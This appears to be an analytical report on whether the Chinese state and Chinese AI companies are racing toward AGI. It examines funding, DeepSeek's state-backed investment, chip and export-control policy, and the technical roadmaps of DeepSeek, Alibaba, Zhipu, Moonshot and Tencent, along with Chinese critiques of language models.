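Public speeches are limited evidence on this question. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in early 2025 that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed this as diplomacy meant to avoid frightening Washington. Loke gives more weight to Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Loke reads Xi's stress on openness as an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of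 a few months is decisive. The Believer's objection applies to this speech too, because Xi was also courting developing countries that China hopes will use its models.

### Where the money goes

The Chinese state spends heavily on AI. The New York Times, as summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, cites an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In February 2026 Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing where the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. He told entrepreneurs and researchers there that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.

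A race to AGI would need that kind of concentration, but most of the state's money is not concentrated that way. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced support for AI worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. ChinaTalk's Believer emphasizes the launch, where the bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security before an audience from every major economic ministry. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, helped chair the event.

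The money is for the whole AI industry, including chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft). It amounts to $28 billion a year, much less than the $100 billion a year that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with its partners, aimed to spend. The Believer replies that the chairman named computing centres as a priority, so a good part of the money may go into hardware that AGI research needs. That is possible, but a data centre can just as well run hospital software. The package also includes loans, leases and insurance as well as equity. Lenders expect repayment, so loans suit a robot factory better than a laboratory with no product.

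The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the term that ChinaTalk translates as "AGI" in one of its funding rounds, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. But the projects in that round aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, by 2025, too few to win a race to AGI. DeepSeek had started with about ten times as many, and the largest American clusters had around 100,000.

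DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, within weeks of the company's breakthrough. These meetings show official approval more clearly than financial support. ChinaTalk's Skeptic observes that hardware companies, such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD, got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li supposedly discussed the government's annual work report, which then promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang had asked for an AGI programme, the report did not mention it. The Skeptic also recalls that an earlier premier, Li Keqiang, praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, and that Alibaba later became a target of the crackdown on technology companies.

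### The state buys into DeepSeek

The best new evidence for a race is the change in the state's relationship with DeepSeek in 2026. In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reported that an $8.8 billion national AI fund was set to lead DeepSeek's first outside financing. The "Big Fund", which the state created to make China self-sufficient in chips, was also involved, although it had no known previous investments in Chinese language-model companies. By July, Graylin and colleagues were describing DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with a valuation based on its status as a national champion and the expectation of long-term state support. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* later reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined a round of nearly $16 billion.

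The state has therefore bought a stake in a company whose founder says its goal is AGI. When ChinaTalk judged the debate in early 2025, the Believer had no evidence this strong.

It still does not show that the state set the goal. Tech Times reports that Liang opened the May round to offer employees shares after rivals had begun to poach DeepSeek's researchers. The terms then under discussion, up to $4 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion, would have given all the new investors together around 8 percent. One of the few public records of the price came from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested in one of the funds buying a stake. That fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that price, DeepSeek is worth about 351 billion yuan. Investors who pay that much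 may simply expect to make money.

Governments at every level also want shares in start-ups, with no special interest in AGI. Graylin heard in Shanghai that the state assesses regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A mayor can improve all of these by attracting a robotics company. Firms that want to sell abroad often resist this investment, because foreign customers may distrust a company that the Chinese state partly owns.

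The US government has put BAAI, the Beijing institute behind the Wudao models, on the Entity List, which means that American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention the listing as an obstacle to cooperation on AI safety. The listing reflects American officials' view of how close BAAI is to the Chinese state, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese officials have asked BAAI to do.

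### The "two bombs, one satellite" proposal

In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, the prominent researcher who directs BIGAI, proposed that China raise the development of AGI to the level of a modern "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era national programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Chinese politicians still use that programme as a model of what the country can do when it puts its best scientists and scarce resources behind one goal. Zhu made the proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which can advise the government but cannot make it act.

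The Politburo and Beijing's city government both took up general AI within two months. But after ChatGPT, the leadership hardly needed Zhu to draw its attention to the subject, and the city's measures were mostly about large models, which Zhu does not think will lead to AGI.

The state did not launch the programme that Zhu proposed in 2023. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found that Xi sometimes invoked "two bombs, one satellite" in general terms but had not turned it into a concerted push for AGI. Later that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government only told officials to "explore" paths to general AI.

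Hannas and colleagues describe a state that funds several routes to AGI at once, including large models, brain science and AI that learns in the physical world, with national money behind institutes in Beijing and Wuhan. They would object to looking for a single crash programme. The National Natural Science Foundation, for example, has a funding guide for AGI research. This is good evidence that the state supports AGI research and wants to keep its options open. But governments support fusion power and quantum computing in the same way, and spreading money over many approaches is close to the opposite of what Zhu asked for.

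### What Beijing will give up

A government racing to build AGI should be willing to sacrifice other things it values, such as safety. Mint reports that Chinese officials recognise the possibility of catastrophe but will not slow down while the United States is ahead. This is consistent with a race, but also with the belief, which Mint found among engineers at the leading Chinese laboratories, that their models are too far behind the American ones to be the dangerous ones.

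The leadership could also sacrifice political control for AGI, but its record here is mixed. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but released it to the public only months later, after the regulator had finished its rules and granted a licence. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle in which policy swings between control and growth, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. If the leadership put AGI before everything else, it would have loosened control and not tightened it again.

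Chip imports are the clearest test of whether the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. After Washington relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. It did so even though Chinese AI companies were short of computing power.

China's limits on chip imports are strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence against a long race. A leader who expected AGI in two years would take every available chip, while one who expected it in fifteen might accept slower progress now to stop depending on an American supplier who could cut China off later. The limits are consistent with Johnson's reading, in which control of the whole chain from chips to models is part of the AGI strategy. But a flood of imports would be equally consistent with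 it, so the chip policy does little to support it.

### Chan's indicators in December 2026

In February 2026 Chan argued that Beijing's actions would reveal its intentions better than its words. A state racing for AGI, in Chan's view, would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, pool the country's computing power under central control, and stop companies from giving away their best models. Chan found that Beijing was doing none of these things at the time.

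Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports have become harder to interpret. Graylin and colleagues report that in July 2026 Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, accessed through partners abroad. Moonshot, for example, has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones. Import limits hold companies back less if they can rent better chips abroad, so Beijing can protect Huawei's home market with less harm to the laboratories than the limits suggest. The limits are still evidence against a sprint, but weaker evidence than they were in February.

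The Chinese state has taken few steps towards central control of computing. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, describes the planned national computing network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, many of them in small clusters that stood partly idle. Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

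The state has a growing say in who gets Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects the chipmaker SMIC to expand its advanced production in Shanghai, with the government helping to decide who gets the capacity. The government could use this influence to favour an AGI project. But Triolo expects the first users of Huawei's new 8,192-chip system to be mainly Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and state-owned enterprises, rather than independent laboratories that can get Nvidia chips. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would more likely send the first machines to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

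Policy on open models has changed the most. In February, Chan could note that the government promoted them heavily and that leading companies kept releasing them. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Two weeks later, The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the Commerce Ministry had asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights (trained parameters).

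Between these two reports, Xi praised openness at the Shanghai conference, and the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Graylin saw three possible explanations: the companies did not yet know about the restrictions, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions would be narrower than reported.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that favours the last of these. They proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

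- training that used at least 10^26 calculations, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as overall performance, usage or training efficiency.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion, so more models are likely to exceed 2 trillion. The top-ten test is the hardest to predict, because ranking organisations disagree and a model needs to do well on only one measure.

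The proposed rules have wide exemptions. They would not apply to weights that companies have already published. A ministry spokesperson said that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences, which would let a company go ahead once it had registered (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The ministries took comments until 15 November, but they made exporters of the listed technologies start registering at once. In ChinaTalk's view, the ministries want better data on what leaves the country before they decide what to license.

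If officials grant the licences as freely as the spokesperson promised, Moonshot could publish its next large model much as it published Kimi K3. If they began to refuse them, foreign users could use China's best models as a service but not download them, as is already the case with the best American models. The draft would therefore let Beijing close Chinese models, a real change from February, but would not commit it to doing so.

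The reasons officials have given have little to do with winning a race to AGI. The ministry's spokesperson talked about hackers who might use AI to attack critical infrastructure and about keeping AI under human control. The Financial Times' sources said regulators wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups. The regulators may have been thinking of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

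Chan's test also has a weakness that will matter more as Chinese models improve. A country that is behind benefits from releasing its models openly, because free models win users and trust abroad and it has no lead to give away. Once it catches up, it has more to protect, whether or not its leaders care about AGI. Tighter controls on Chinese models could therefore mean that Beijing has joined the race to build AGI, or only that Chinese companies now have technology worth protecting.

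## The companies that expect language models to lead to AGI

Most people in China who openly say they want to build AGI work for companies that train large language models. They believe that a network trained to predict text already has much of what an AGI needs, and that more computation will supply some of the rest. They disagree about what is still missing and in what order to add it.

Several of these companies compared views on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes translated talks by Zhipu's Tang Jie and by Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models. It also covers a talk by Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and a panel that Tencent's Yao Shunyu joined remotely. DeepSeek sent nobody, so the sources for its views are interviews and a leaked transcript.

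### Wudao and the early bet on scale

Tang told the summit that in 2019 his laboratory at Tsinghua was doing well in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, which represent facts as webs of linked items. The laboratory stopped work on both and moved everyone to large models. Zhipu started the same year.

Wudao, which Tang led at BAAI, was the first big result of this change of direction. Its second version, in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The team could train a model that large because it used a mixture of experts, a design that splits parts of the network into many smaller ones and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The number of parameters can then grow much faster than the computation each word requires. DeepSeek and Moonshot use the same design today.

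Chinese researchers were betting on scale well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but a huge parameter count did not give China an equivalent chatbot. ChatGPT owed much of its usefulness to further training on people's judgements of its answers. Today's companies inherited people and experience from Wudao more than a working product.

Even those already training language models did not know how long the approach would last. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked Lin whether models would still use the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, three years later. Lin did not know. He told the summit he regretted not pushing the chip team harder, because the Transformer was still in use.

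### DeepSeek's staircase

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng said "our destination is AGI". He was explaining why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama. He said copying makes sense for a company that wants a product quickly, but DeepSeek needed to get more ability out of limited resources. One result was a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others. It used 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the common version.

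DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap at that point. Liang named three bets: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and language itself. He liked mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, so a model can teach itself to a high level, much as programs did with the board game Go.

By May 2026 Liang was describing a definite order of steps to investors, according to a Chinese transcript of a four-hour online meeting. When the transcript began to circulate in July, neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Speech-recognition errors garble some passages, but it is probably genuine in outline. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported a month before the leak that Liang had told investors DeepSeek was interested only in whatever makes models more intelligent. Fan and Li (2026),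 in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify the text. But their sources said DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because online reports of Liang's remarks had frustrated him.

Liang compares progress in AI to a staircase:

1. A language model learns from text.
2. It reasons by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Liang calls this the step of 2025.
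3. It becomes an agent, which uses tools to carry out long tasks. This is the step of 2026.
4. It keeps learning from experience after its training.
5. It does AI research and builds its own successor.
6. It works in the physical world, doing housework and caring for old people.

Each step uses the earlier ones, and each eventually reaches its limit. Liang says chain of thought made models better than the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming but did not produce AGI. He expects agents to fall short of AGI too.

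He illustrates the gap with the example of a new employee. Given complete instructions and background, he says, today's AI already does better than people. But a recruit who has spent two months at a company knows who Xiao Wang is when the boss asks for him. Someone would have to tell an AI what Xiao Wang's job is, where to find him and what to watch out for when approaching him, and nobody can write down everything like this. If an AI could spend two months learning the job as the recruit did, it could replace them.

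Liang expects the fifth step to follow from the fourth, since a system that can learn any job can learn to do AI research. He calls this a "singularity" but expects a gradual process in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. As a modest version of this, DeepSeek already wants each model to be useful first of all to the staff building the next one. Coding agents are a priority partly for this reason, according to *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026). Robots come last because training them now would take a lot of data and human labour, and Liang would rather leave that work to a self-improving AI.

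Leading laboratories had already taken the first three steps when Liang spoke, so his predictions begin with the fourth. He admits that nobody in the world has found a method that works for that step. He likens the search for one to a lucky draw that anyone can enter, because it takes ideas and very few chips. In the meantime, he says, half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data.

Liang also says DeepSeek will not work on video generation, which he considers good business but irrelevant to intelligence. It will not work on world models for now either, a loose term for models that learn how an environment behaves. Multimodality was one of his three bets in 2024, but he now considers it a "component", like web search, that DeepSeek will build because users need it.

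### Research before revenue

DeepSeek's treatment of its customers mostly fits Liang's claim that AGI comes first. When the chatbot's user numbers surged around the Spring Festival of 2025, he did not try to turn it into a super-app. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company considered closing its consumer products but kept them because users were so loyal. Liang says DeepSeek has no sales staff and tries to keep assigned work to less than half of its researchers' time so they can spend the rest on their own ideas.

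DeepSeek also charges less than it could for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It sets the price to recover the cost of a server in about ten months. Liang believes that doubling the price would hardly reduce use and would nearly double income. He says staff cheered in the company chat when he once cut a model's price to a quarter of what it had been.

Even at DeepSeek's low prices, a server that lasts five years and pays for itself in ten months earns back its price six times, before the cost of research. The low prices also protect DeepSeek from competitors that sell access to its open-weight models. Liang doubts that other companies could run the models cheaply enough to make a profit at those prices.

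Liang's reasoning is commercial but long-term. He compares today's revenue to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and would rather improve his chances of getting the watermelon than stop to collect seeds. This makes sense only if he believes AGI is attainable, so DeepSeek's pricing is fair evidence that he does. The evidence would be stronger if the company were short of money, but Liang told the investors that it was not.

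### Alibaba and superintelligence

Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), Alibaba's chief executive, sees AGI as a step toward superintelligence. In a September 2025 speech, reproduced in English in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he called AGI inevitable and said its purpose was to free people from 80 percent of their routine work. He said superintelligence would then solve problems in medicine, energy and interstellar travel.

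Wu described three stages. In the first, models learn from what people have written. In the second, which he thought had begun, they use software and physical devices to pursue goals that people set. Coding matters most in this stage, because an agent that can write software can do the work of an engineering team. In the third, models improve themselves and surpass people.

The third stage requires self-learning, in which models build their own training systems and every interaction adjusts their parameters a little. It also requires raw data from the physical world. Wu gave the example of a carmaker planning next year's model from customer surveys and meetings, which contain only people's summaries of what cars and drivers do. He argued that an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car.

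Wu thinks AI must learn directly from the physical world before it can surpass people, while Liang thinks AI can improve itself first and deal with the physical world later. Liang's order is plausible for AI research, where most experiments run on computers, but Wu's argument is stronger for developing cars and medicines. Lin made a similar point at AGI-Next, saying that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has not transformed drug development, because people still have to run the physical experiments.

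In September 2026 Wu named recursive self-improvement as the specific route to superintelligence, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026). In this process, a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds training data and evaluates the results, then repeats the cycle. Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen3.8-Max had completed 33 such cycles in a month of fully automated runs, and that its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis had risen from 40 to 45.

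This result is more concrete than anything else Chinese companies have offered for the later stages of their roadmaps. It also raises a difficulty for Liang's staircase, because the model helped to improve itself without first being able to learn on the job. But some of the five points came from other kinds of further training, and Alibaba did not say how many. 李 writes of "zero participation" by humans, whereas Wu described "limited human involvement", according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026).

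Alibaba is pursuing both approaches. It plans to build much larger models, and it also makes the video generators and world models that DeepSeek avoids. Wu argues that AI needs more than a clever brain, and that it must also understand voices, expressions and movements as people do.

### Zhipu and the human mind

Tang bases his sequence on human development. Children first memorise, then learn to reason, and he thinks large models have followed the same path. He looks for the next steps among the things people still do far better than models.

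The next one is perception. Tang wants models to combine sight, sound and touch into one understanding of a scene, as people do. He calls this sensory integration and expects it to help models finish long tasks on phones and computers, so that AI can take on a whole occupation and later enter the physical world.

Memory comes next. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang adds a fourth level, the record humanity keeps in places like Wikipedia. Training gives a model much of this fourth level, but the model lacks a good equivalent of the other three and cannot easily add new knowledge to what it already knows.

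The last step is reflection and self-awareness. For Tang, this partly means that a model should be able to explain why it produced an output and what it was trying to do, which researchers could test. He also suggests that AI might one day be conscious, which is much harder to test. He told the summit that researchers disagree about whether large models can be self-aware and that he is "somewhat supportive" of the idea.

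Tang uses the comparison with children to list the abilities that models lack, but it does not show that a machine has to acquire them in this order. Models already write better code than most adults, yet, as Lin complained, they still confuse left and right in pictures. Tang himself expects machines to surpass people by combining strengths that people lack, such as vast storage and fast search.

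In July 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agentic skills. Users then found that it could not write a working version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Zhipu's engineers fixed this by collecting many real programming environments and training the model in them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model tries a solution, a program checks whether it works, and training makes successful attempts more likely. No comparable check exists for self-awareness, so the method does not obviously extend to Tang's last step.

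### Moonshot, MiniMax and the cost of attention

Yang Zhilin's talk at AGI-Next focused more on technical detail than on predictions. He argued that agents would become more capable if models learned more from each token (a word or piece of a word) and handled longer contexts (the text a model can take into account at once).

Moonshot improved the first with Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters together and evens out the change so that a few patterns do not dominate. Yang reported that this doubled token efficiency, so 10 trillion tokens could teach a model about as much as 20 trillion had before. This matters because good text is limited. Muon also made training unstable in very large models, where some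 attention scores grew out of control. Moonshot addressed this with QK-Clip, which scales down the parameters responsible whenever the scores get too high, and used it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

The second improvement reduces the computation that attention requires. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons. That is half a million for 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for a million tokens, so a text a thousand times longer takes a million times as many comparisons. An agent that makes two or three hundred tool calls in a row, as Yang said K2 could, builds up a very long text.

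Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers S, so that each new token costs the same however long the text is. The drawback is that new entries blur old ones. Kimi Linear, Moonshot's newer architecture, reduces the blurring with what researchers call the delta rule. Each token supplies a key k (roughly, what the information is about) and a value v (the information itself). The model looks up what the table already holds under that key, Sk, and writes in only the difference:

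new S = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

β sets the strength of the correction. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up the key after the update returns exactly v. So if a contract first sets a deadline of 3 May and later moves it to 10 June, the model can replace the old date instead of storing a mixture of the two. Moonshot's version also lets parts of the table fade at different rates and keeps ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers.

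Yang reported that this design beat full attention on long tasks and ran 6 to 10 times faster. He also argued that Transformers had overtaken an older design, the LSTM, mainly because they did better on long texts. An LSTM also carries forward a memory of fixed size, so Kimi Linear depends on a better rule for updating its memory, plus some ordinary attention, to overcome the older design's weakness.

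MiniMax had already tried a similar approach. Its main models of early 2025 used mostly linear attention, but it returned to full attention with M2 that October because linear attention did worse on multi-step reasoning. MiniMax also develops video, speech and image products, the kind of work Liang considers a distraction from AGI.

Muon and Kimi Linear improve the results from a given amount of data and computing, which is useful whichever theory of how to reach AGI turns out to be right. Yang gave the summit a broader reason for continuing. Quoting a conversation with Kimi, he said that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation.

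### Tencent and the long-term organisation

In 2025, Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨) left OpenAI for Tencent, where he is chief AI scientist. A different Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇) moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind the same year.

Yao talks more about the kind of institution that could develop these abilities than about their sequence. According to NDTV, he said at an event in Beijing in June 2026 that his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organisation" in China. It would need basic research, product development and exploration of untested ideas.

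At AGI-Next, he had explained why the last of these was needed. Chinese teams are quick to copy proven methods, but nobody knows how to give a model long-term memory or continual learning, or whether it is possible. He said that researchers in China still prefer safer problems. Yao praised DeepSeek for caring less than others about leaderboards.

Yao also thinks China may have an advantage in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably. Such models could serve Tencent's users well while remaining far below human level. An AGI organisation inside the company would have to compete for people and chips with the teams that build these models.

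### What is still missing

Nearly everyone on this route says that models need to remember more and keep learning, but they do not all mean the same thing.

Yao told AGI-Next that "autonomous learning" covers several different abilities. A chatbot can adapt to one person's style, a coding agent can adapt to a company's software, and a scientific system might become an expert in organic chemistry from scratch. Each needs different data and a different measure of success. He thinks autonomous learning has already begun, and gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose makers retrained its models every few hours on user data. He finds it harder to imagine what success would look like. If a company announced a self-learning model, he asked, would the model have to make money as a trader, or solve a scientific problem that people had failed to solve?

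Tang was sure that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026, probably involving continual learning or memory. Lin thought progress was almost linear and only felt sudden to users. Lin also said that attempts at memory had so far been disappointing, because a model that recalls past conversations and keeps using someone's name does not seem much smarter.

Tang's prediction has not clearly come true. In May, Liang still knew of no working method for continual learning. Alibaba's self-improvement runs in September are the best candidate in China, but they retrain a model in cycles rather than having it learn as it works.

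Longer contexts might not solve Liang's problem of the new employee, even though a company could come close to feeding a model everything a recruit reads and hears in two months. At 30,000 words a day for 40 working days, that would be 1.2 million words. Lin said in January that Qwen could handle over a million tokens, and several million in internal tests. But Lin's experience with memory suggests that having a record of what happened is different from having learned the job.

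They also disagree about whether one model's intelligence is interchangeable with another's. Wu calls tokens the electricity of the future, a commodity that a few giant cloud companies will supply. Yang rejects the comparison because models produce tokens of different quality, and he thinks future models will need more "taste". Liang told an investor that AI's taste and intuition are already fine. Each view suits the speaker's business. Alibaba sells computing, Moonshot needs customers to prefer Kimi to cheaper models, and DeepSeek competes on price.

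### Intelligence efficiency

Tang's most original contribution at AGI-Next was "intelligence efficiency", the capability gained per unit of investment. He called scaling the "dumbest" way to improve a model, though he accepts that it works and expects Zhipu to keep doing it. He worries about diminishing returns. He said training data grew from perhaps 10 terabytes to 30 in early 2025 and might reach 100, but a company could spend one or two billion on such an increase and get very little back.

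To illustrate the measure with invented figures, suppose a company spends 100 million yuan on training and its model's score on a difficult test rises from 40 to 60 points, a gain of 0.2 points per million yuan. The company then spends 1 billion yuan on a much larger training run and the score reaches 70, a gain of 0.01 points per million. If a new learning method could raise the score from 60 to 70 for 200 million yuan, the gain would be 0.05 points per million, five times that of the larger run.

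The weakness of this measure is that points on a test are not equally valuable. Discussing business customers, Yao imagined a worker with ten tasks a day, a strong model that gets eight or nine of them right, and a weaker one that gets five or six. The worker does not know which of the weaker model's answers are wrong and has to spend extra effort checking. In the example above, the expensive step from 60 to 70 could be worth more than all the earlier progress if it lets customers do much less checking.

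Tang and Liang also disagree about the returns to scaling. Liang told investors that he had seen no ceiling to scaling and that DeepSeek chose the size of its models by what it could afford. He said that people in Silicon Valley might say scaling has reached its limit, but that Chinese companies are far from that point. If Liang is right, a Chinese company should spend most of its extra money on chips, whereas Tang's view would imply spending more of it on new methods.

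Alibaba's 33 cycles would be a good test of intelligence efficiency, but its announcement gave the gain of five points without the cost.

### Recruitment, fundraising and conduct

Liang told investors that DeepSeek's one essential interest is keeping its team together, and he credits the goal of AGI with doing so. In 2024 he made a similar point about recruitment, saying that the best people want to work on the hardest problems. The goal can still be sincere, since researchers can see what the company works on and a goal it didn't pursue would probably not keep them for long.

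Fundraising is a better reason for suspicion. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra describes a "faith gap" in China, where people in technology constantly talk about AGI without believing in it, and sees Wu's 2025 speech as a sign of change. ChinaTalk's introduction to the essay accepts that Wu seemed sincere but gives more weight to the rise in Alibaba's share price. The shares rose again, by about 5 percent, when Wu spoke in September 2026. That day he predicted that machines, which now do less than 3 percent as much thinking as humanity, would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much as humanity. That would be a more than 33,000-fold increase in machine thinking, which Alibaba's cloud business sells.

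DeepSeek is harder to explain in this way, because Liang declared his goal well before he wanted outside funding. When he said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, he also said that the company had no plans to raise funds in the short term.

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in 2026. Sinocism (2026) lists 20 billion from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. The national AI fund put in 1 billion. Liang's contribution is much stronger evidence of his commitment than a speech, but it also protected his control of the company, and Fan and Li report that his fortune more than doubled after the round, to $36 billion.

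The most useful evidence is what a company gives up for research. DeepSeek has passed up income from video generation and higher prices. Zhipu promised in July to put AGI ahead of its apps for two years. That promise will mean more if Zhipu keeps it when growth slows, which is hard for a publicly traded company. MiniMax's founder has given up his salary, but he could do that without changing the company's research.

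How a company uses its computing power may be the best measure of whether it believes its own roadmap, because every company on this route is short of computing power. Lin said at AGI-Next that serving customers took up the vast majority of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI and others put a huge amount into the next generation of models. Tang replied that people like Lin needed more time away from that work. If a company gave a large and stable share of its chips to continual learning with no product in sight, that would suggest it believed its roadmap.

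Openness is a more ambiguous sign of a company's motives. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for the public. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, said the aim was to bring AGI sooner, whoever builds it. A company might help its competitors because it cares more about AGI than about winning, or because it wants developers everywhere to use its technology.

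Liang expects to build a machine that can design its successor, but ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in his four-hour meeting with investors. That may reflect optimism, or the meeting's focus on money. The investors asked detailed questions about chip depreciation and a possible stock market listing, but apparently none about what would happen if he built such a machine.

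## Chinese arguments that language models will fall short

Liang, Tang and Yao admit that language models lack memory and continual learning, but they expect to add both. Other Chinese scientists think the method itself is flawed. Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, has argued since ChatGPT appeared that language models will not lead to AGI, a view he repeated to Tencent Tech in July 2026. The same month, Li Guojie, a member of one of China's national academies, said that the Transformer alone was unlikely to produce real AGI, according to the 21st Century Business Herald.

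Most of the critics' arguments are stronger against a network that has only learned to predict text than against the leading systems of 2026, which also use software tools, take in images, and learn by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) gathered many of these arguments for CSET in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. They held that the same objections apply to models that handle images and sound.

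### Data and energy

Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University in Shanghai, says that language models consume too much data and computing power. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, also criticizes their low computational efficiency. Xu Bo, the director of the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming partly blame backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards through a network to find how much each parameter contributed to an error. They would improve it or replace it with learning rules closer to those that brain cells follow.

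A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million in ten years. Large models train on trillions of words or pieces of words, and even one trillion is more than 13,000 times as many as the child hears.

The comparison changes if it includes what the child sees. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, estimates that all public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). He concludes that text contains too little data to produce human-level intelligence, which is the opposite of Zheng's conclusion. They can both be right if people learn from a richer kind of data and also get more out of each word.

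Inefficiency doesn't show that language models cannot reach AGI, because an AGI that was very expensive to train would still be an AGI. None of the critics CSET quotes specifies a data or energy requirement that would put AGI out of reach. Training methods are also becoming more efficient. For example, a Moonshot optimiser halved the text needed for a given result.

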